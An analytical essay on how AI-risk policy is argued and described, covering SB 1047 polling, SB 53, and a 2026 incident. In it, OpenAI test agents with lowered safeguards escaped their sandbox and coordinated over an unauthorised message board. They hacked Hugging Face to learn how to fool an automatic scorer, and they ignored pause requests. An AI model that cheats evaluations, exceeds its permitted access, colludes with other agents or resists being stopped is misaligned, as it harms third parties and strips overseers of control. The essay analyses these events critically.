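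A campaigner who uses job losses to argue for compulsory tests of AI systems' hacking ability distorts the case, because voters will reasonably expect the law to protect their work and it won't. Job losses are a better argument for a pause in AI development, but the reason for the pause affects when it should end. A pause to protect workers could end once they had new jobs or compensation, while a pause to prevent extinction should last until developers can show that they can control the next system. Voters who have heard only about jobs might agree to lift the pause years too early.

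Legislators may also act on the stated concern about jobs or children and do nothing about extinction. Faced with anger about unemployment, a government could pay for retraining and leave frontier models alone, which many legislators would find sensible. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. A legislator who agrees could satisfy voters worried about jobs and children without passing any of the measures the campaigner wanted. Trippenbach and colleagues show that some messages are more appealing than others, but they don't show that the resulting pressure would produce laws against catastrophic risk.

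True stories about children can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They acknowledge that the suicide of Adam Raine, a minor whose death led to a lawsuit over a chatbot, may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are. They still recommend telling vivid stories of present harm, regardless of how common the harm is. A campaigner who tells such a story without saying how often it happens relies on that error. If voters then support a stricter law than they would have if they had known the real numbers, the story has distorted the case for the law.

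So substituting one reason for another isn't always distortion, but it becomes distortion easily, and the campaigner has a simple way to avoid it. She can lead with jobs and also give her main reason:

> We want a pause because we think companies could lose control of more powerful models, and that could kill a great many people. Experts disagree about how likely this is. A pause would also give workers more time to adapt, and we would support it for that reason alone.

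This might persuade fewer people than an advertisement about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning catastrophe wouldn't make readers care less about everyday harms, but it could still make the message less credible. Neither they nor Trippenbach and colleagues compared a message that gives both reasons with one that hides the more alarming reason. If the campaigner wouldn't support a pause for the sake of jobs alone, she should leave out the last clause and present the help to workers as a side benefit.

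## California's SB 1047 and the polls about it

Most of those campaign messages did not argue for any particular law, but in 2024 Californians had a specific bill to debate. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test whether the models could cause a catastrophe, and to take reasonable care to prevent one. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Legislators amended the bill several times before passing it, so a claim about it that was accurate in June could be false by September.

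### What the bill required and why

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the rules applied to any model that a developer trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, if the computing power cost more than $100 million. They also applied to a new version of such a model if someone used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. The American Prospect reported that no known model was thought to have cost $100 million to train. The developer of a covered model would have had to:

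1. Protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan (with trade secrets removed) before training it.
2. Test whether it could cause a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to install safeguards, before releasing it.
3. Hold it back if an unreasonable risk remained.
4. Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

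Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included equally severe harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Courts already use reasonable care as the standard for most accidents. People meet it if they take the precautions a careful person would take, even if something still goes wrong.

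The Attorney General could sue developers who broke these rules. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to the public.

The basic reason for the bill, stated in its opening findings, was that future AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The big developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models, but Wiener (2024) argued in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the rules should be compulsory because a company can drop a promise when its leaders change or its competitors catch up.

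In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that GPT-4, then among the most advanced models, was unlikely to be capable of causing a critical harm, and that models above the bill's threshold might turn out to be harmless. The bill therefore depended on a forecast about models that nobody had built, and its supporters could not have relied on that forecast under Rawls's rule about uncontroversial science.

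People also heard different accounts of the danger. The committee called the bill a strong framework for oversight, given the threat of a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Wiener's letter doesn't mention extinction, and he told KQED that the harms were ones "people are trying to perpetrate today". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, wanted to hold Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power", according to a press release from the California State Senate. These reasons are compatible, and the bill covered both misuse and models that act on their own. But someone who heard only Wiener's version might not have realised that loss of control was one of the reasons for the bill.

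### Three claims against the bill

Three of the opponents' claims concerned provisions that legislators later changed.

| Provision | Text after the June amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly report on compliance | A senior officer certifies it under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs it, with no mention of perjury |
| Fine-tuned versions of covered models | Covered from 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, whatever the cost | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million |
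| Ability to shut down | Applies to "a covered model", and to derivatives the developer controls | Applies only to models and derivatives the developer controls |

About 140 startups signed a letter organised by Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. The letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. That was false even in June. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury in California means willfully stating that something is true while knowing it is false. An officer who honestly but wrongly believed a model was safe would have committed no crime.

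Opponents had a better argument. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, largely accepted Wiener's account of perjury but objected to what officers would have to swear to. Officers would have had to describe how much harm a model might reasonably cause and how likely their precautions were to fail, which are both matters of judgement. An officer who left out some unlikely disaster might worry that a prosecutor would later accuse him of hiding it. His lawyers would tell him to list every conceivable risk, so the state would learn less from the report. This objection is sensible, and it doesn't depend on the claim that honest mistakes would lead to prison.

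*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, was based on an earlier version of the bill. It wrongly told readers that every developer of a covered model had to certify, before testing the model, that it had no hazardous capability. The certificate was optional. Developers could use it to avoid many of the bill's duties, and the bill protected those who reported an honest error. The California Chamber of Commerce complained more fairly that developers would have to judge a model's abilities before the model existed. The Assembly committee also found this confusing and removed the option in June.

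Legislators removed the perjury clause in August, so anyone who repeated the warning about jail in September was describing an earlier version of the bill.

Wiener wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz replied that some AI startups raise well over $100 million to train their models. That is true, but most people who hear "startup" picture a few founders with little money, and the bill didn't apply to companies like that.

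The firm also pointed out, correctly, that the clause on fine-tuning had no minimum cost. Wiener was wrong about this, though he did mention fine-tuning elsewhere in the same letter. If 10<sup>26</sup> calculations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> would cost about $30 million. Few small companies could have paid that in 2024, but computing power gets cheaper. The $10 million minimum later fixed this problem.

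But the firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The duties fell on "developers", which the bill defined as people who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the fine-tuning threshold. The firm also counted three existing models as above that threshold, but its figures were for training them from scratch, for which the threshold was more than three times as high.

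The bill could still have hurt startups outside its scope. If a court ordered a developer to shut down a model, every small company that had built a product on it would lose access.

Developers of open-source models let anyone download them, and can't switch off the copies afterwards. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher at Stanford, therefore argued that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI. The original text limited the shutdown to computers that the developer or a data centre operator controlled. In June the Assembly committee rewrote the definition to reassure open-source developers, and told them they could "rest easy". But one line of the new definition applied to "a covered model" without that limit, which strengthened the opponents' argument. Wiener wrote in July that the amendment had made the limit "crystal clear", but that line left it unclear until legislators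 fixed it in August.

Open-source developers still had some reason to worry. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from the open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a company had not taken reasonable care if it let anyone download a model with dangerous abilities, although a jury might decide the same under existing law. So Li was wrong about the final bill, but Wiener was also wrong to write that it did "nothing to stifle" open-source development. The bill would generally have allowed companies to publish open models, but it might have stopped them from publishing one that could help someone kill thousands of people. Many supporters would have considered that a good reason to pass it.

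### What supporters left out

Supporters simplified the bill too. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi told readers that the main duties applied "if and only if" they wanted to train a model with at least $100 million of computing power. This leaves out companies that spend $10 million on fine-tuning, but hardly any company does that, so it would have misled very few people.

The other common simplification, that the Attorney General could sue only over an actual or imminent catastrophe, matters more. Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. According to the Assembly committee, an imminent threat was already enough for a court order in June. Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek a court order as soon as a developer broke the rules, and a fine after a single injury. The *Open Letter Supporting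 SB1047 from Academics* nevertheless listed mass casualties or $500 million in damage among the conditions for holding a developer financially responsible. A Brookings article correcting other people's errors also stated that the Attorney General could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent.

These statements made the bill sound weaker than it was, presumably to calm its critics. But whether the state can act before a disaster is a central question about any safety law. A voter who wanted early action might have dismissed the bill as useless.

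Some journalists made the opposite mistake. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would have made companies "legally liable for harms caused by AI models". The report left out that companies would be liable only if they had failed to take reasonable care, which made the bill sound much harsher.

### Four descriptions of one bill

Pollsters asked Californians about the bill throughout the summer, and each described it differently. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the May poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran the July poll, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned the August poll, reported in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey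 regarding AI* (2024). AIPI agreed the wording of the September poll with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who had criticised the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll | What people read about the bill | Arguments against it | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsor, May (800 people) | Developers of the most powerful AI must test it and add reasonable safeguards against catastrophes, such as a power grid shutdown or biological weapons | None | 77% | Not published in the summary |
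| AIPI, July (1,000) | Developers must run safety tests, and are liable for catastrophic harm if they didn't take precautions | Supporters are fearmongering; red tape; companies would leave; small and open-source developers would suffer most | 59% | 20% |
| Chamber of Commerce, August (1,005) | A new state agency would decide how companies can develop AI; small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars | Companies, investment and jobs would leave | 28% | 46% |
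| AIPI and Ball, September (1,018) | Developers need safety protocols, audits and certification; a new state board would regulate them; the Attorney General could sue | Power in the industry would become more concentrated; open-source AI would suffer | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's description omits the bill's purpose. It mentions neither safety tests nor any harm they might prevent, so people had no reason to support the bill unless they already liked regulation. Just before the description, they had read in another question that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The reference to small startups was also misleading, because a company could face a $20 million fine for a first violation only if the model's computing power had cost at least $200 million.

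A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question used language directly from the bill. Wiener replied that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". He had a point, but the sponsors' poll was also obviously flawed, because it gave people no reason to oppose the bill.

These polls are not a proper experiment, because they reached different people in different months, the bill changed between them, and the Chamber offered "neutral" as an answer where AIPI offered "not sure". But AIPI's three polls that summer found 59%, 65% and 70% in favour, a range of only 11 points. The Chamber's result was 31 points below the lowest of these, most likely because of how its poll described the bill.

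Single polls provide better evidence because the same people answered several questions a few minutes apart. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill and 22% were unsure. When the pollsters asked whether their representatives should vote for it, 47% said yes and 38% were unsure. In the September poll, support fell from 62% to 54% when people compared a longer set of arguments from each side, and to 48% when they also learned who was on each side. Supporters still outnumbered opponents at the end of the interview.

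The answer options also matter. In September another co-sponsor paid for a national poll, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), which described the bill in almost the same way as the May poll. It found 78% for the bill, 12% against and 10% not sure. The next question, whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, had no "not sure" option, and 80% chose "sign it". The press release, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), put that figure in its headline. In July, AIPI had asked Californians a similar question but let them answer that they were unsure, and 52% wanted Newsom to sign.

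Most people in these polls had probably never thought about the bill before, so their answers were reactions to a paragraph rather than settled opinions. Still, majorities supported the bill in each of these polls that explained its purpose, including the one that a critic helped write. It's reasonable to conclude that most Californians liked the idea of making AI companies test for catastrophic risks, even after hearing some objections.

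The polls can't support much more than that. In early August, AIPI's *Poll* asked whether companies should be allowed to black out parts of their published safety plans (51% said no and 25% yes), though few people can have had a firm view about this before they were asked. It also asked whether the state should enforce safety standards before any harm occurs (69% said yes). AIPI's director called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the unamended bill.

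None of the four descriptions mentioned the $100 million threshold, although much of the public argument was about who the bill covered. They also left out how likely a catastrophe was and what the rules would cost. A fuller description of the final bill could have been shorter than the one that AIPI and Ball agreed on:

> The bill applies to companies that spend more than $100 million on computing power to train an AI model, or more than $10 million adapting one that large. They must test whether the model could help cause mass deaths or $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent that. No known model has cost enough to be covered, and experts disagree about whether future models will be so dangerous. Supporters want safeguards in place before such models exist, while opponents fear that the rules would slow useful research and discourage companies from publishing open models.

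### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It selected them by size and cost, but he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that they applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was actually developing.

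The bill's text partly supports his point about small models. From 2027, a state agency could have updated the number of calculations, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum. So if a cheap model had turned out to be dangerous, the state would have needed a new law to cover it.

The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the bill's tests and safeguards concerned critical harms. A company whose model wrote recipes would have had to assess whether the model could also help someone build a weapon, but not the recipes themselves.

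Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, called the veto message insincere. It argued that nobody had opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models, and it blamed the veto on Newsom's wealthy allies. The post also makes a good argument against regulating uses instead of models. If terrorists adapt a powerful model to help them make a weapon, a rule that applies only to users would depend on the terrorists obeying it. Newsom's message doesn't address this argument. His reasoning fits better with risks from ordinary businesses, such as a company that puts an unreliable model in charge of a water supply.

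### A narrower case for SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state on AI. A working group on frontier models published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to follow its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in late September 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented SB 53 to legislators as narrower than SB 1047 and as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. Large developers would have to publish their safety plans and a report on each new model, and explain whether and how they dealt with catastrophic risks, which the bill defined as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill set no standard that the plans had to meet. (Wiener had called SB 1047 "light touch" too, so that phrase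 alone would not have told a voter how different the two bills were.)

Later amendments dealt with some of the objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that by September, companies that made less than $500 million had lighter duties, and developers were exempt for false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. Legislators had also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

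The case for SB 53 is easier to make to people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. They can support it if they think the risk is serious enough that the public should know what developers are doing about it, whereas supporting SB 1047 meant accepting that future models might be dangerous enough to keep off the market. The justification for SB 53 is therefore closer to one that all reasonable citizens could accept.

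The link from the measure to safety is weaker, though, because a published plan helps only if someone reads it and can press the company to improve it. Advocates don't always make this clear. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that most voters in one congressional district opposed their congressman's efforts to weaken "California's strongest AI protections", presumably including SB 53. SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish how they check their own models, but a voter could easily take the phrase to mean that the state checks models for danger before people use them.

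## From the Hugging Face incident to the AI Kill Switch Act

SB 1047's supporters had to argue from a forecast about models that nobody had built, but by July 2026 supporters of a federal bill could cite an actual incident. AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced the break-in, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and presented it as a response.

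The victim, the company responsible, the press and the bill's sponsors all described the incident that week, and what readers learned depended a good deal on whose description they saw.

### One week of descriptions

Hugging Face blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that can use software and take many steps without a person approving each one. The company said it didn't yet know which model the agents used or whether they had reached customer data. Axios' headline, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), stayed close to the company's wording.

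On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said it had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. It described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and wrote that they had looked for secret information to "cheat the evaluation". The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was sober again, though it mentioned one model instead of two.

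Other journalists used a stronger word, "rogue", and attributed it to OpenAI, although its announcement doesn't contain the word. DW's headline, on an article by Fatimah (2026), was *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. NPR's was *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced that two of its models "had gone rogue".

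This mistake made OpenAI look evasive in a way it hadn't been. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, complained that the companies were using the phrase "going rogue" to blame the model instead of their experiment, but journalists had supplied the phrase. His broader complaint about shifting blame holds up better, because OpenAI's account of the break-in mostly describes what the models did, with little about the engineers who set up the test.

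Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to the press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol "went rogue, escaped its testing sandbox, and hacked its way into Hugging Face". The release doesn't mention the reduced safeguards or the unreleased model, and both affect whether the bill would have applied.

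### What "rogue" implies

Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the word "rogue" suggests the agent rebelled or became malicious. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told him that the agent had cheated on a task OpenAI gave it, and had not rebelled or become malicious. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant only that the agent had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended. The two men used "rogue" in different senses, and a reader could take it in several others.

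| What a reader might take "rogue" to mean | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| No person approved each step | Yes. The agents took thousands of actions on their own, though people had chosen the task, the tools and the permissions. |
| The agents did things OpenAI didn't want | Yes. OpenAI had not asked them to break into another company. |
| They wanted to rebel or to hurt people | No. They were trying to pass a test. |
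| Nobody could have stopped them | Not shown. They were running on OpenAI's own computers. |
| OpenAI was not to blame | No. It had reduced the safeguards, and it didn't notice the break-in for a week. |

Even people who accept the word "rogue" make some of these distinctions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", but adds that the agents never copied themselves to computers outside OpenAI.

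Critics proposed three other descriptions. Woodward's "cheating" is right about the motive, but it makes people think of a student cheating in an exam, which doesn't usually involve stealing another company's passwords. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", according to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026). That describes what OpenAI got wrong but not what the agents did once they were out. The third description, that people's decisions caused the breach, became more common in the autumn.

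Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* rejects such attempts to play the event down. It grants that in some sense the AI was only doing what OpenAI told it to do, but assumes nobody had thought to add that it shouldn't hack other companies for the answers. The post is right that following an instruction in a way the person who gave it would have forbidden is a serious fault. But that fault is different from malice, and most people who saw "rogue" in a headline would not know which of the two it meant.

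The choice of description matters because each one suggests a different remedy. If a machine rebelled, the obvious remedy is an off switch. If containment was poor, Congress might instead set security standards for company laboratories. If managers made bad decisions, it might make companies pay for the damage. A single sentence could have left all three remedies open: "AI models broke out of an OpenAI test and hacked another company to cheat on it, after OpenAI had reduced their safeguards."

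### How the facts changed

Both companies revised their accounts over the following weeks, and Dubach tracked the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face corrected the length of the attack to about four and a half days, including two and a half inside its own systems. It had also stated firmly that some of the datasets the agents reached contained answers to the test, but revised this to say that the datasets appeared to be connected with the test. On 28 July OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Dubach doesn't count such changes as failures, because what would mislead people is changing a claim without telling them. That seems right, although a correction on a company's web page reaches far fewer people than the original headline did.

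Some early coverage was reassuring. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* drew on a researcher's remark that "the front door was left open". He was referring to some accounts on other services that the models had also entered, so his remark didn't show that the attack on Hugging Face had been simple.

On 26 August OpenAI published a full report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. Greenblatt's summary of the groups' findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, without permission, to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts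 the figure of 700 with the "one or two agents" of earlier accounts.

That contrast partly confuses agents with models. OpenAI had reported two models in July, and there were still two in August. Most of the agents were copies of the internal prototype, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* therefore describes the 1,200 agents as one model run 1,200 times. This is a useful correction for anyone imagining 1,200 different systems, but it isn't very comforting, because OpenAI had meant most of these copies to work separately and they pooled their discoveries anyway.

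The explanation of the motive also changed. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers within hours of finding one another. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer didn't include the check the agents were trying to get past. It was still accurate to say that the models cheated, but not that they broke in to steal the answers.

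The correction about detection was less flattering to OpenAI. Its July announcement credited its security team with discovering the activity "internally". But the team's alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off and three days after it had told the public. An internal team had also seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI may not have pieced this together by 21 July, but it knew the date of its own alert. Readers of the announcement would reasonably have thought that OpenAI caught its models while the activity was still going on. The announcement was close to what the Supreme Court calls a half-truth, and it made a law on reporting or monitoring look less necessary than it was.

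### Did commentators exaggerate the agents' independence?

After the August reports, accounts of the incident became more dramatic. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network saw "a whole emergent AI society", and a widely shared blog post described several AI "civilizations". In October, Higgins (2026) criticised these writers in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* for repeating the industry's claims about how powerful its agents were. Those he criticised included Lieu, who had posted that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack".

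Lieu's sentence is more accurate than Higgins allows. Greenblatt reports that one agent organised much of the cheating, and that others recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their runs early and send back information about the scorer. But he does not report that the agents chose a leader, and "kamikaze" suggests that an agent died, when a program only stopped running. The talk of civilizations was much further from the evidence, since OpenAI itself noted that the agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

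Higgins overcorrects as well. He writes that the agents coordinated as people had instructed them to. OpenAI does train some models to work in teams, and it thinks the habit spread from that training, but it hadn't enabled communication for many of the tasks where the agents started communicating. Higgins is more accurate about the limits of the independent investigation. OpenAI supplied the data and set the scope, which covered one week of the agents' behaviour and excluded whether its safeguards had worked.

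The argument that people were to blame had a similar history. In September the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which had used "rogue" in July, published an analysis that blamed human decisions. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) retold it for conservative readers and concluded that AI "remains a tool". In Townhall's version, engineers watched the model exploit a weakness and let the experiment continue to see what it could do. Staff did allow tests to continue after warnings, but according to OpenAI's report they did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until a week later. Townhall's readers could conclude that better behaviour by a few engineers would solve the problem, and see no need for the monitoring that OpenAI lacked.

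Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the argument more carefully, with dates, in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July another alarm revealed a more serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The company made partial repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who ask why the model misbehaved may end up building OpenAI's defence.

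They also write that there is "no evidence" the agents could not be controlled. Nobody seems to have tried to shut the agents down and failed, but the timeline they give complicates this claim. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible, shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training and running models on 25 July, and found one last version still active on 29 July. If loss of control means that operators cannot readily stop a system, it is not obvious that OpenAI had control during those nine days.

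### What the bill requires

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies. A company that fell under the rules would have to:

1. Keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down.
2. Report a "covered incident" to the Secretary within 15 days of learning about it.
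3. Carry out an emergency order, which the Secretary could issue after determining that a covered incident had occurred.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it might only slow a model down. Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider and could also go to court, but asking the Secretary would not suspend the order.

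The bill's name is misleading. Anadolu Agency explained that officials would have no button for turning off AI systems and that companies would carry out the orders themselves. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9917, in committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Would the incident have counted?

Lieu's office wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face break-in and an earlier dispute about Anthropic's models. A careful reader would conclude from this that the bill would have applied to both. The table compares the bill's tests with what happened at Hugging Face.

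| Test in the bill | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Developing the model took more than $100 million of computing power | Probably met. OpenAI hasn't published the costs, but it describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. |
| The company offers the technology to outsiders | Met for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the internal model, which did most of the hacking. |
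| The company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year | Met by OpenAI's products together. The internal model had earned nothing. |
| The event was outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | Doubtful. It began in a structured test and ended on another company's servers. |
| The event caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or the model resisted shutdown, hid something from monitors or pursued an unintended goal | Probably met, because the agents pursued a goal OpenAI hadn't intended. |

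The tests about outsiders and revenue depend on what "such technology" means. If it means one particular model, the bill wouldn't cover the internal prototype. But it also wouldn't cover even a bestselling model in its first year, because that model had no revenue the year before. Congress is unlikely to have wanted that, so a court might decide that OpenAI qualifies because of its products as a whole, and that its duties then extend to any model whose development cost is high enough. The Secretary could also settle the question by updating the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology, which the bill allows.

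The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. The bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing "in a controlled environment". Government lawyers could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a phrase it doesn't define, and that an official hacking test is highly structured. The Secretary couldn't settle this by rewriting the definition, because the power to update definitions doesn't extend to covered incidents.

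In July, Anadolu Agency similarly called the incident a warning about what such systems could do, but not necessarily one that would have activated the law. The sponsors could have said this too. Instead, they claimed that the bill addressed the incident, which distorted the link between the risk and the measure, even though most of what they wrote about the incident itself was true. Naming only GPT-5.6 Sol added to the distortion, because the bill covers that model more clearly than the other one.

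Their other example fits no better. The press release described Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models as so good at hacking that the Department of Commerce had to use an export law to shut them down. But being good at hacking is not a covered incident, so the Secretary could not have issued an emergency order against those models until one of them did something on the bill's list.

Timing may be part of the explanation. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's notice and eight days before OpenAI's. The sponsors evidently had a bill ready when an incident seemed to prove them right. The date also weakens the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", since its sponsors couldn't have been reacting to an incident that nobody had announced.

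### The case for passing it anyway

The AI Kill Switch Act could be worth passing even if it wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident that made it famous. Its sponsors' main reason, which doesn't depend on the incident, is that no federal law requires the companies with the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. Lieu argued that this matters more as AI moves from answering questions to taking actions, such as making payments or controlling transport. In August he pressed for the bill to pass within the year because, he said, advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

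His allies supported the bill for different reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared it to the brakes that let a car go fast, and thought companies with reliable controls would sell more AI. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, called the bill a step in the right direction and wanted more done about the risk of extinction. Someone who holds the convergence view of public reason would welcome their agreement. The sponsors also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Those voters may well have assumed that this capability would cover the models a company tests in private.

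Critics replied that a switch was the wrong tool. Klonick, a law professor, thinks a switch addresses the problem of a machine that is too powerful, whereas the incident revealed a company that had turned off safeguards and contained its test badly. She would rather require incident reports, independent audits and security standards for internal tests, and make companies liable for harm to others. The bill already includes incident reports, as she notes, but it excludes the kind of testing she is worried about, and its audits only check that a company has obeyed an order. Companies' confidential reports would also be exempt from freedom of information laws, so the public would learn little from them.

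The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* supports Klonick's point about internal use, noting that there are no federal requirements to report on internal models or incidents involving them. The institute nevertheless calls the incident a clear warning shot. Klonick ties her remedies to the view that companies are ordinary firms that cut corners, but people who fear that AI will escape human control have just as much reason to want those remedies.

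Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in Reason that he doubted officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop an attack. He expected them to misuse it, and thought companies might do only what the rules required and stop competing on safety. He also said that OpenAI's system "was directed to do something, and then did it", but he left out that nobody directed it to attack Hugging Face. His worry about misuse deserves more attention, because the official who issued an order would also be the first to review it.

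His point about speed is right for this case. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't learn that its models were responsible until 20 July. OpenAI had no reason to use a switch that week, and the Secretary would have had no reason to order it to. OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier, when the alarms went off, but it chose to continue, and requiring it to have a switch would not have forced it to use one.

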